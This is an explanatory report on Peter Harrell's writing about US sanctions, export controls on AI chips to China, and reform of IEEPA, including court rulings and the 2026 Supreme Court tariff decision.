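# Peter Harrell on designing sanctions and export controls for technology competition with China

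## Who Peter Harrell is and the tools he writes about

Peter Harrell is an American lawyer and former official who writes about economic statecraft, the use of economic rewards and penalties to pursue foreign policy goals. Most of his work concerns the penalties. He helped run US sanctions at the State Department, worked on sanctions and export controls at the White House, and now advises companies that have to comply with both. Since 2018, much of his writing has dealt with China, a rival whose economy is too large for the United States to isolate.

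Harrell joined the State Department's Policy Planning Staff in 2009 and served from 2012 to 2014 as deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions, according to *Peter Harrell*, his biography at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. From 2015 to early 2021 he practised law privately and was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank. In 2021 and 2022 he was President Biden's senior director for international economics, reporting to both the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. His work included supply chains, the review of foreign investment, and sanctions and export controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

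He is now a nonresident scholar at Carnegie and a visiting scholar at Georgetown University's Institute of International Economic Law. Georgetown Law also describes him as an attorney who advises companies and investors on legal and geopolitical risks, including sanctions and trade compliance. His clients therefore have a stake in the rules he writes about.

### The tools

Harrell's CNAS work uses "coercive economic measures" as a broad term for limits on trade, investment and finance that are "intended to impose economic costs on a target", either to serve a strategic aim or to press a foreign government, group or person into policy concessions. He, Elizabeth Rosenberg and Edoardo Saravalle defined the term in CNAS's *China's Use of Coercive Economic Measures* (2018), and *A New Arsenal for Competition* (2020), which he also co-wrote for CNAS, uses the same wording. The term includes tariffs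 but not foreign aid or preferential trade deals.

Because of the "or" in the CNAS definition, a measure can succeed without changing the target's policy, provided the cost it imposes serves a purpose. For example, a shortage of parts weakens an army even if its government does not change its mind. If concessions were the only aim, such a measure would have failed. Much of Harrell's later advice depends on distinguishing between winning concessions and imposing costs.

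Sanctions are bans on dealing with named people, firms, banks or governments, often with a freeze on their assets. In 2020 the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, then chief executive of Hong Kong, and she publicly complained that she had to keep piles of cash in her apartment because no bank would deal with her. Harrell (2024) observes in *Has the US reached "peak sanctions"?* that even Chinese banks changed their behaviour, but Lam did not change the way she ruled. Such bans get their power largely from the dollar, because banks worldwide need access to dollars and the US financial system, and few will risk that access for one customer.

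Secondary sanctions are threats to penalise firms in third countries for dealing with a party the United States has sanctioned. Harrell gives the example of an Indian oil refinery. In late 2022 the United States and its allies capped the price of Russian oil by barring Western shippers, insurers and banks from handling it unless it sold at or below a set price. The cap did not apply to a refinery that paid more but used Russian ships and non-Western banks. With secondary sanctions, Washington could threaten to cut that refinery off from dollar finance anyway. Other governments resent being told whom their companies may trade with, so American officials have used the threat sparingly. Harrell suspects that this caution has partly backfired, because a refinery that risks penalties only when it uses Western channels has a strong reason to help build others.

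Export controls restrict goods, software and technology rather than money. Sending certain items abroad requires a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also writes the rules. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies used export controls to cut off Russian access to semiconductors and other high-tech products. Harrell (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Economic Warfare* that the controls hurt Russian arms production and that Moscow turned to Iran and North Korea for ammunition and weapons.

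A control can also apply to a particular buyer. Exports to foreign parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence. In October 2019 the department added several Chinese artificial intelligence and surveillance firms to the list over their suspected part in China's detention of about one million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. When the Trump administration applied the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, factories outside the United States could no longer sell Huawei chips designed or made with American software or tools.

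American officials have come to use these tools far more often. Harrell wrote in 2024 that the United States imposed more than three times as many sanctions a year in 2022 and 2023 as it had a decade earlier. Annual entries on the Entity List rose even faster. The government publishes no annual count, so Harrell used data compiled by C4ADS, a private research group, and found an average of more than 445 entries a year over the previous four years, compared with just over 60 ten years before. His figure includes amended entries as well as new ones, so it overstates the number of newly restricted companies.

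Two statutes authorise most of this activity. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for "many of America's economic sanctions programs", as Harrell (2019) writes in *How to Reform IEEPA*. *No More IEEPA Tariffs?* discusses the Supreme Court's later ruling that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main legal basis for US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips.

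### Why AI chips became a target

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. To train one, a developer passes huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until its output improves. To run it, the developer applies the finished numbers to each user's request. Both jobs consist mostly of simple arithmetic in enormous volume. AI chips do that arithmetic in parallel, and the most advanced models need thousands of them linked together. Only a few companies, in the United States and a handful of allied countries, can make such chips or the machinery behind them, which gave Washington unusual leverage. In October 2022 BIS used that leverage to restrict sales to China. *Where the Chips Fall*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, describes three layers of controls. The first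 covers the advanced chips themselves, the second covers the software for designing them and the machines for making them, and the third covers the components China would need to build its own machines. For the chips, the rule set thresholds for total processing power and for the speed at which one chip exchanges data with others. Less advanced chips stayed on sale. Nvidia, the leading American designer, soon produced versions of its best chips with slower links that stayed under the limit, and in October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and lowered the threshold for processing power.

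Harrell was in the White House when the 2022 chip rules came out. His Carnegie biography lists his work on the Russian measures but doesn't mention the chip rules, so it gives no basis for calling him their architect. He defended the diplomacy around them soon afterwards. In *Testimony for the House Financial Services Committee*, Harrell (2023) told Congress that effective controls on high-end semiconductors need only five participants: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. He thought including more countries would add potential spoilers but no leverage. The rules have kept changing, most recently with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on the use of chips in overseas data centres.

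### From a missing strategy to the limits of the tools

Harrell's work on economic coercion by and against China started with Beijing's methods. For the 2018 CNAS report, he and his co-authors studied nine cases since 2010 in which China had applied economic pressure, seven of them on its own. Washington publishes its sanctions and export rules, but they found that Beijing prefers to step up customs inspections, encourage boycotts through state media or pressure a particular company, and can deny doing any of these for political reasons. They wanted the United States to organise its response by studying its own weak points, working more closely with allies and spending public money on innovation, on the theory that China would find it hard to punish a supplier it could not replace.

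CNAS (2019) lists Harrell on the project team for a report on financial technology and economic coercion. According to the summary in WilmerHale's *Economic Dominance, Financial Technology and the Future of US Economic Coercion* (2019), US coercive measures were likely to remain powerful in the near and medium term.

Harrell and his colleagues worried about how Washington used that power. In the April 2020 CNAS report, they wrote that US policymakers "have yet to develop a strategy" for deploying these tools against China. Officials had imposed some measures without agreeing on the final goal, and had at best a loose understanding of what each tool could do. Pressure by the United States alone was also achieving little. American tariffs had contributed to a fall of about 20 per cent in Chinese exports to the United States, but China's total exports were flat in 2019 because sales to other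 countries had grown. The report proposed improving US coercion by setting clearer objectives, sending clearer signals, assessing costs honestly, and working with allies.

By the end of that year the advice had widened. In July 2019 CNAS set up a task force of former senior officials, business representatives and academics. Harrell and Rosenberg (2020) were the principal writers of its December 2020 report, *America's Use of Coercive Economic Statecraft*. They told the incoming administration and Congress to state clear objectives and to measure both effectiveness and costs. They also advised spending "at least as much effort" on the positive tools of statecraft, such as economic renewal at home, international finance and development incentives, and favourable trade measures. Thirty-nine members signed the report, including Harrell, so the advice is not his alone.

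Harrell gave his own version after he left government. His February 2023 testimony puts investment in American technology and industry first among three pillars, ahead of export controls and other protective measures. A month later, in *The Limits of Economic Warfare*, he used the task force's proportion again and asked Washington to be "at least as focused" on its other tools as on economic coercion. This time the other tools were military strength, help for allies' cyber capabilities, and information campaigns. His reason was Russia, which was still fighting its war. Its economy had shrunk by a little over two per cent in 2022, when some forecasters had expected ten or more. Harrell concluded that sanctions can do real damage but rarely make a target change course.

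This was only partly a change of view. In January 2019, while still at CNAS, Harrell (2019) had already urged the United States to erode Russia's economy and budget over time, and had warned against "overestimating the U.S. ability to alter Russia's strategic objectives". Four years later he gave the same warning as a general rule, and he soon applied it to China. In "How to China-Proof the Global Economy" (Foreign Affairs, 2024), he wrote that neither decades of inducements nor the tariffs, sanctions and controls that followed had changed Beijing's behaviour, and that Washington should accept this and choose targeted, achievable goals.

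Despite the limits he saw, Harrell calls in the same article for new export controls on biotechnology, advanced manufacturing and other sectors. He no longer hoped that pressure would reform the Chinese government, but he still wanted to deny it particular technologies.

His 2024 paper on "peak sanctions" adds a separate worry, that unilateral US financial sanctions will lose some of their force as rivals build ways to pay each other outside American reach. When Western governments cut most of Russia's major banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, domestic payments in Russia moved almost seamlessly to home-grown systems. The share of China's foreign trade priced in its own currency had also risen, from roughly 20 to 35 per cent since 2020. Harrell does not expect anyone to displace the dollar, but he wants Washington to make more use of secondary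 sanctions and to find new sources of leverage. His argument does not transfer directly to chip controls, which rely on a lead in technology rather than on payment systems. But chip controls could weaken in a similar way, since, as he noted in Foreign Affairs, Beijing also responded to them by investing more at home.

Lately he has focused more on agreements and investment. In the CNAS podcast episode *What's an Economic Security Agreement and Why Does the U.S. Need Them?* (2025), he discussed bringing export controls into formal trade deals. In an American Affairs article, he argued that the United States should put Japanese and South Korean investment funds into breakthrough technologies and manufacturing.

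### The texts behind the reconstruction

Harrell has not published a single framework for designing a coercive measure. The US government still lacks a shared one, according to CNAS's *Why the United States Needs Economic Coercion Doctrine* (2026), which Harrell did not write. This report assembles its own sequence of steps (set the goal, choose the target, assess the cost, pick the statute, make the measure durable) from separate pieces of advice that Harrell gave, sometimes with co-authors.

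Harrell wrote seven of the main texts alone. *The Limits of Economic Warfare*, "How to China-Proof the Global Economy" and the "peak sanctions" paper deal mostly with goals and costs, and the 2023 testimony deals mostly with allies and investment at home. *How to Reform IEEPA* concerns the choice of statute. Harrell (2025) returned to that subject in *The Limits of IEEPA*, which surveys the limits that courts have placed, or might place, on that law. Harrell (2025) comes closest to asking for a framework by name in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, where he wants a more systematic one for the narrower subject of Chinese software and connected devices. The other three main texts are the joint CNAS reports of 2018, April 2020 and December 2020, and any point that rests on only one of those reports should be attributed to all its authors.

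## Setting the goal, choosing the target and counting the cost

### What a measure can achieve

Harrell advises officials designing a measure to decide first what it is for. They can aim for behaviour change (making a target government alter its policy) or capability reduction (leaving the target less able to do something, whether or not its policy changes). In most of his writing, he treats capability reduction as the realistic aim. He finds that sanctions often do heavy economic damage, but the target government usually keeps its policy.

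Harrell has seen both outcomes in Iran. In the early 2010s US financial sanctions cut Iranian oil exports by more than a million barrels a day, and in 2015 Tehran accepted sharp limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief. President Trump later left that deal and reimposed sanctions, which drove exports from 1.8 million barrels a day in 2017 to a low of 450,000 in 2020. This time Iran sped up its nuclear work. Trump's sanctions hurt Iran at least as much as the earlier ones, so weaker pressure can't explain the worse result. Harrell blames many such failures on American officials who "ask too much of our economic tools". Trump had asked for more than the earlier sanctions sought, because he wanted concessions on Iran's activities across the region as well as on its nuclear programme.

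Trump made an even larger demand of Venezuela, that President Nicolás Maduro leave power. The country's economy shrank by a further 50 per cent between 2017 and 2020, but Maduro ended the period more entrenched. Harrell thought President Biden was right to ease some sanctions in 2023 in exchange for smaller gains, such as help with migration and a little more oil on the world market.

Harrell supports the point with two studies of past sanctions. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 170 cases from the First World War to the early 2000s and found that roughly 30 per cent succeeded, or about half when the goal was modest. A 2016 think-tank report found a success rate of 38 per cent in 24 US cases after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harrell sums up the research as "around 40%", which is generous, since the larger study found a lower rate. He considers 38 per cent quite good for foreign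 policy, especially compared with the war in Iraq, which cost an estimated $3 trillion.

Such percentages depend on what a study counts as success. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), Emily Kilcrease, who directs the economic security programme at CNAS, rates 20 US campaigns as a success, a failure or mixed. She judges each by whether Washington achieved its stated foreign policy goal, even if diplomacy or military force was largely responsible. She therefore moved Venezuela from failure to mixed after a US military operation removed Maduro, but that change is weak evidence that the sanctions worked. The ratings are her own judgements, though she checked them with other specialists.

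Her tables list five successes, six mixed results and nine failures, though the tally may not mean much. Only one of the successes, the controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, began after the 2015 Iran deal. Those controls aim to constrain China rather than persuade it, which fits Harrell's view.

Russia fits it less well. Western governments first threatened sanctions to deter the invasion of Ukraine. When that failed, they used sanctions to cut Russia's revenue and weaken its arms industry. Russia's economy shrank far less in 2022 than some forecasters had expected. Harrell attributed this partly to the war itself, which pushed up energy prices and raised Moscow's oil revenue by an estimated 20 per cent. He also pointed to Russia's years of preparation and to the fact that the sanctions spared most consumer goods and dozens of banks. He still thought the measures worthwhile, because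 they left Russia with less money and fewer parts for the war.

Kilcrease considers the export controls on Russia a failure. Western microelectronics kept turning up in Russian weapons on the battlefield, because ordinary chips pass through layers of distributors that neither the manufacturers nor the US government can fully trace, and because China kept supplying them. She and Harrell disagree largely because she judges the controls by whether they denied Russia the technology it needed to keep fighting, rather than by whether they left Russia weaker than it would have been. Yet she counts a long delay as a real achievement when she judges the chip controls on China. Officials who choose capability reduction as their goal still have to decide how much reduction would be enough, and by when.

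Some trade specialists think China's policies can still be influenced. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Peter Harrell on a More "Targeted" Trade Strategy* (2024), a reply to Harrell's Foreign Affairs essay of that year, argues that Washington could still win gradual changes in Chinese economic policy by working with allies through World Trade Organization rules. It concedes that unilateral tariffs won't bring significant change, so it favors trade law and diplomacy rather than the kind of pressure Harrell doubts.

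### Why the target has to be narrow

The United States has seriously harmed Iran and Venezuela by shutting them out of markets and banks they could not easily replace. But China is the largest trading partner of dozens of countries, and the April 2020 CNAS report that Harrell co-wrote concludes that Washington "cannot simply isolate China from the global economy". It therefore recommends limiting Chinese actions in areas that matter to US national security and strengthening the sectors where the United States has lasting leverage.

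The campaign against Huawei shows how much depends on where the United States has leverage. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, citing violations of US sanctions on Iran. American suppliers soon realised that they could legally keep selling to Huawei by making the goods in their overseas plants. Huawei's revenue rose that year because sales grew strongly in China, while sales elsewhere were flat.

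In 2020 Washington closed off the overseas route by applying the foreign direct product rule. This had a much greater effect, because American companies dominate the specialised software and machinery that a modern chip factory can hardly run without.

Commentators wrote Huawei off, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes verdicts such as "lethal blow" and "crippled". But in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, a fairly advanced type that the controls should have prevented it from obtaining. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC made the chip, probably with stockpiled equipment and machines just below the export-control limits, and probably at higher cost and lower quality. Huawei's share of the world telecoms equipment market rose from 29 per cent in early 2018 to 31 per cent in 2024, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington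 think tank (ITIF, 2025).

ITIF concludes that the controls backfired, but market share is a poor test of that. Huawei lost customers in many rich countries and replaced them with sales at home and in the developing world, so a stable share can hide real damage to its technology. Kilcrease judges the results "mixed", largely because she can't tell whether Washington meant to punish sanctions violations, hold back Huawei's 5G business or destroy the company. Harrell and his CNAS co-authors complained of the same confusion in their April 2020 report, noting that Trump had suggested a trade deal could settle the matter.

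In the Foreign Affairs essay, Harrell calls for targeted goals but also for new controls on biotechnology, advanced manufacturing and other sectors, and complains that Washington has applied its policy of reducing dependence on China too narrowly. These positions seem to conflict. One way to reconcile them is to judge each control by its purpose rather than count the controls. Harrell also wants to cut tariffs on Chinese clothes and furniture, which raise prices for Americans and bring little strategic benefit. By that standard, a long list of controls can still be a targeted policy if each one serves a definite purpose.

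That works better in theory than in the sectors he names. For advanced chips, he could list the five participants whose cooperation would be enough. He offers no such list for biotechnology, and he counts China among the leaders in advanced manufacturing. He also justifies the wider controls on more than military grounds. He wants to stop China from copying American advances and then making the United States dependent on it for vital products, a concern that could apply to almost any promising industry. Kilcrease describes a similar broadening under Biden, whose officials promised a "small yard" of protected technologies. She writes that the yard may have been small, but it held all the most important technology and seemed to keep growing.

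### Who bears the cost

Harrell argues that US policymakers have generally kept the cost of sanctions low for the economy as a whole, though he admits that it can be large for individual firms. ITIF estimates that the controls on Huawei cost Intel, Qualcomm, Teradyne and other American technology companies more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. Foreign suppliers may take some of the business that American companies have to refuse. When that happens, the United States loses the revenue and Huawei still gets its parts. ITIF includes Japanese companies among those that gained.

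Companies also pay to comply. Harrell cites a survey of annual spending on financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. He gives the total as $65 billion in his text and $61 billion in his footnote. Both figures include the cost of preventing money laundering as well as complying with sanctions.

Retaliation is harder to plan for. In autumn 2025 the Commerce Department announced that the Entity List would also apply to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, a change that could have added more than 20,000 Chinese entities. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in products from household goods to fighter jets, and the United States paused its rule. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American leverage over semiconductors would outlast Chinese leverage over rare earths if both sides escalated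 as far as they could. Kilcrease is less confident, because China also dominates older types of chips, chip packaging and the final assembly of electronics. She suggests that technology controls may last longer if they stay below the level that would provoke a strong response. Her reasoning also supports Harrell's narrow approach, because a smaller target gives China less reason to retaliate.

American measures can also hurt allies. After Canada detained Huawei's chief financial officer at US request in 2018, China jailed two Canadians for nearly three years. The chip rules of October 2022 nearly forced Taiwanese and South Korean companies to shut factories they owned in China before Washington granted exemptions.

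In a 2020 report, Harrell and his co-authors recommend that officials assess such costs more rigorously. Congress could make this a legal requirement. The need for it is greater with China than with earlier targets, most of which were too small to do much damage in return. That is partly why comparing sanctions with the Iraq war makes them look better than they should.

### Allies and secondary sanctions

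Harrell argues for working with allies because a target that loses only its American suppliers can buy elsewhere. If every capable supplier stops selling, it has to do without or build its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies make other essential chipmaking tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments eventually adopted controls in line with the American ones. Kilcrease attributes this to both persuasion and the threat that Washington would otherwise apply its own rules to their companies.

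Harrell proposes secondary sanctions for countries that will not join. He thinks the West's reluctance to use them is one reason Russia's economy held up, though he concedes that they carry "substantial diplomatic costs". He rules out sanctions on China's international payment platforms as diplomatically unworkable.

The foreign direct product rule raises the same difficulty for technology. One version bars the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, although neither party to the sale is American. Kilcrease finds that allies will tolerate this kind of reach when they already share the aim, but Washington tends to retreat when they don't. In 1981 President Reagan blocked equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe and applied the ban to European companies. Several governments ordered their firms to ignore it, and Reagan gave way.

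Kilcrease prefers to win cooperation with positive incentives, and she wants officials to decide beforehand whether they are willing to punish the countries most likely to break ranks. Harrell's argument has a gap here, because a secondary sanction works only if the foreign company believes the threat. Washington has penalised hundreds of Chinese entities for helping Russia evade export controls, but has avoided broader action against China even though some Biden-era officials believed that Beijing was systematically supporting the war effort. An Indian refinery or a Chinese bank could reasonably expect the same caution.

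### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The main objection to Harrell's approach is that chip controls take revenue from American companies and give Chinese rivals a protected market. *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that the restrictions have hurt US exporters and accelerated Chinese innovation. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that nearly a third of the sector's revenue comes from China. Critics fear a "death spiral" in which American firms lose Chinese sales, spend less on research and then lose their lead.

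The usual reply is that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks technological self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as domestic ones become more capable. The Made in China 2025 plan set out such ambitions well before the chip rules. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, yet Beijing kept pushing its companies towards domestic technology. This is stronger evidence, because relaxing American restrictions should have eased the push if they had been its main cause.

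The test is imperfect because by 2025 Chinese buyers had already learned that Washington could cut them off. The reply also explains the government's motives better than those of private companies. Critics of the controls point out that many Chinese firms had preferred American products because they were better, and Kilcrease accepts that buying Chinese has since become a commercial as well as a political necessity. A Chinese toolmaker that once struggled to find a customer can now improve its machines by working with a chip factory every day. So the controls probably sped up Chinese development in some areas, even if China's ambition predated them.

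It is harder to judge how far that development has gone. *The Chip War With China Is Failing*, a 2026 Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, reports that China's toolmakers have matured faster than seemed plausible a few years ago and that Huawei is building factories for commercial 7-nanometre production. But it also describes SMIC reaching advanced generations by pushing foreign equipment beyond its rated limits, which suggests that SMIC still depends on that equipment. Kilcrease cites an optimistic estimate that a Chinese prototype of ASML's most advanced machine could produce working chips by 2030, but she expects a full replacement to take more than a decade from the original restrictions. She also reports that affected American firms have kept up their research spending, largely because demand for AI has boomed elsewhere.

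On that evidence, the controls have delayed China but will leave the United States with a stronger Chinese competitor later. This would be a poor result if the goal were to change Beijing's policy. It is easier to defend under Harrell's goal of keeping a technological lead, but only if the United States uses the delay to move further ahead, which is why he puts investment at home before export controls. The delay is also shorter when controlled technology leaks to China. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, call the current system "the worst of both worlds" because key technology still reaches China while the controls weaken American firms' incentive to invest.

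### Deciding in advance what failure means

Harrell asks leaders to choose realistic goals and speak honestly about them. He warns that talk of "maximum pressure" or "crippling" sanctions makes it hard to change course even when a policy has plainly failed, as he thinks the one on Cuba has. Kilcrease has a similar worry, and her proposed doctrine would require officials to plan for it. They would need a "theory of victory", which defines the goal and how economic pressure should help reach it, and a "theory of restraint", which sets out what the United States will not do and which costs it will not accept. They would also need a "theory of failure", written before a campaign begins, which lists the conditions under which they will judge that it isn't working. An annual review would check the campaign against all three and could lead to changes or an end to the pressure.

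The theory of failure is her most useful addition to Harrell's advice, because a capability goal is easy to defend after the fact. Supporters can answer any Chinese advance by saying it would have come sooner without the controls, and usually no one can prove them wrong. Defining failure in advance would make the claim testable. For AI chips, officials might specify how many advanced chips Chinese factories could produce by a certain year, or what share of their equipment could be Chinese-made, before Washington had to reconsider. People could dispute the numbers, and Beijing could try to exploit them if they became public. Officials would also need to distinguish a control that had failed from one they had failed to enforce, since loosening the rules would make sense only in the first case.

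## Choosing the legal authority: IEEPA and ECRA

No law requires a president to say in advance how a sanction or an export control might fail. The statute he uses determines how much he must explain and who can overrule him. Harrell has written far more about IEEPA than about ECRA, although AI chip controls rest on ECRA.

### How a president uses IEEPA

To use IEEPA, a president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad, then declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. He can then freeze foreign property and restrict payments, imports, exports and other dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He does this by executive order, and the Treasury usually writes the detailed regulations.

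A president can act very quickly under IEEPA. Harrell (2025) notes in *The Case Against IEEPA Tariffs* that President Biden put sweeping sanctions on Russia into force within hours of the 2022 invasion. By contrast, the first Trump administration took 11 months to impose its first tariffs on China under an ordinary trade law.

An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president tells Congress, within the 90 days before that date, that it will continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* explains that he can renew the emergency indefinitely. He must also send Congress periodic reports on the measures he has taken. Congress can end the emergency with a joint resolution, which the president can sign or veto.

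Harrell considers these checks "largely toothless". Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to curb presidents' use of emergency powers, and the House report on the bill described emergencies as "rare and brief". In his 2020 Just Security article, *The Right Way to Reform the U.S. President's International Emergency Powers*, Harrell shows how far practice has moved from that. Emergencies declared in the 2000s had lasted 11 years on average. In November 2019 President Trump renewed the Iran emergency for the 40th time, in a 200-word document. In January 2017 President Obama signed renewals that weren't due until after he left office, in case the new administration let some lapse by accident. The periodic reports list recent actions and the Treasury's salaries and expenses, but don't analyze whether the measures are working.

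Congress also lost its main way of stopping a president. The drafters of IEEPA assumed in 1977 that simple majorities in both chambers could cancel a measure by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. In INS v. Chadha (1983), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a bill that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, a president can keep an IEEPA measure in force with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

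### Harrell's reforms and the stricter alternatives

In 2019 Harrell proposed three procedural changes. Congress would require public reports on a measure's goals, its economic effects on the target and the United States, and its success in reaching those goals. The government would have to put IEEPA regulations through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's replies. In an emergency the regulations could take effect first, but the president would have to amend them after hearing from those affected.

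The third change would require Congress to vote to keep any measure whose effect on the US economy exceeded a threshold. Harrell suggested $1 billion or $2 billion a year, for example. The vote would come six months to a year after the president acted, giving the president time to build support. The requirement would also reverse the burden created by Chadha, because the president would need a majority in both chambers to keep a measure in place, instead of a third of one chamber.

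His 2020 version is stricter about congressional approval. Every IEEPA action would lapse after an initial period, such as six months or a year, unless Congress voted to approve it. Congress could exempt actions with annual effects below "several billion dollars" if it found itself voting too often. This version leaves out notice and comment but adds a requirement that officials get a warrant before or immediately after freezing an American's assets.

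Others wanted Congress to act much sooner. A bill from Senator Mike Lee would have ended emergency measures after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Harrell objected that Congress was so dysfunctional that this would hamper the response to a crisis such as a coup abroad. He also opposed bills to remove tariffs from IEEPA. He argued that a president without tariffs could still severely restrict trade with China by freezing the assets of its major companies and banning business with them. The president would lose only a milder tool, such as a tariff that gradually moved the supply chain for telecoms equipment from a hostile country to friendly ones.

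The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, thinks IEEPA gives presidents too much discretion with too few checks. Its proposals, as Portside summarises them, include a 30-day limit on emergency declarations that Congress has not approved and a ban on using IEEPA for tariffs. The libertarian Cato Institute would limit new IEEPA declarations to 90 days, require Congress to reapprove continuing programmes every year, and prohibit the use of IEEPA for tariffs or import quotas.

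Harrell's example of a coup is a weak argument against a 30-day limit, since the president could still act on the first day. The danger comes a month later, when a freeze would lapse if Congress had failed to vote, and its target could move the money out of reach. But a long grace period can also do harm, as Trump's tariffs showed. He began imposing them under IEEPA in February 2025. A vote after six months would have come that August, while a vote after a year would have come around when the Supreme Court ruled against them. By then importers had been paying for a year and other governments had negotiated under the threat. For a measure that large, the shorter end of Harrell's range looks much better than the longer one.

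### The limits courts have found

Judges have mostly deferred to presidents on IEEPA. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to suspend Americans' claims to Iranian property as part of settling the hostage crisis. In *The Limits of IEEPA*, Harrell finds that courts have been more willing to push back when a new use of the law directly affects Americans' basic rights.

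The Berman Amendments to IEEPA, which Congress passed in the 1980s and early 1990s, prevent a president from using the law to block personal communications or trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges stopped Trump from banning the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. The TikTok judges relied on these exemptions, while the WeChat judge ruled mainly on free speech grounds. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024 to force TikTok's sale or ban it. A president who used IEEPA to ban a Chinese chatbot could expect similar lawsuits, because people use chatbots largely to exchange information.

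Other limits come from the Constitution. After 11 September 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of several Islamic charities in the United States. Two, in Oregon and Ohio, sued and won rulings that the Treasury had violated their rights. In a 2024 session for congressional staff, summarised in Brookings' *IEEPA and Its Limits*, Harrell said the government had made little use of sanctions against Americans since those cases. Claims that sanctions take private property without compensation have rarely succeeded. He also thought that permanently confiscating a foreign state's assets, as some proposed for Russia's, would almost certainly lead to litigation, because IEEPA clearly allows confiscation only in certain cases of armed hostilities.

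Free speech has since become a problem for ordinary sanctions too. In May 2026 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a set of financial sanctions and travel restrictions on First Amendment grounds, according to an essay by Elena Chachko on the Harvard Law Review's *Foreign Affairs* page.

Cryptocurrency raises the separate question of what counts as property. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Parts of it run on "immutable smart contracts", programs on a blockchain that nobody can change or switch off. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that these were not "property" under IEEPA, so the Treasury could not block them. The court cited Loper Bright, a Supreme Court decision from the same year that ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law (Chevron deference). Harrell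 expects courts to play a larger part in interpreting IEEPA as a result. Brad Brooks-Rubin, a former State Department sanctions adviser who spoke at the same Brookings session, thought Tornado Cash might be an outlier and that judges would usually still defer on national security.

Harrell's limits do little to protect a Chinese technology company with no presence in the United States. They mainly help Americans and foreign services that Americans use to communicate.

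### The tariff ruling

In 2019 and 2020, Harrell argued against removing tariffs from IEEPA, assuming that the law already allowed them. By January 2025, with Trump about to use IEEPA to impose tariffs, Harrell was urging courts to hold that it did not authorize them, though he warned that courts "may well" disagree.

Harrell pointed out that IEEPA lists the president's powers in detail without mentioning tariffs or taxes, and that no president had used it to impose a tariff in 48 years. Trump's best precedent was a 1975 decision that upheld President Nixon's temporary 10 per cent tariff under an older wartime law, whose wording IEEPA repeats. Harrell answered that Congress wrote IEEPA to give presidents less power than the older law did. Congress had also already addressed tariffs like Nixon's in a 1974 trade law, which capped them at 15 per cent and 150 days.

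In a December 2025 article, Harrell and Jennifer Hillman argued that the power to ban all imports from a country does not imply the power to tax them. They were answering the most intuitive argument on the other side, that a president who can impose a ban should be able to do something milder. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tariffs, Embargoes, and License Fees* (2025) excerpts their article at length. They pointed out that Congress has often granted one power without the other. Biden used IEEPA to ban Russian oil in 2022, for example, but Congress authorised higher tariffs on Russian goods. The two measures also work differently, since an embargo stops the trade while a tariff lets importers keep buying if they pay the tax.

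On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports. The majority said that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

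The Court reached the result Harrell had asked for, but only three justices relied on the argument he thought most persuasive, the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, a president needs clear permission from Congress for a step of great economic or political importance. Three other justices thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough. The ruling therefore gives less support than it might have to someone challenging a very large embargo or investment ban as a major question. Scott Anderson of Brookings nevertheless suggests that the decision may threaten more than Trump's tariffs.

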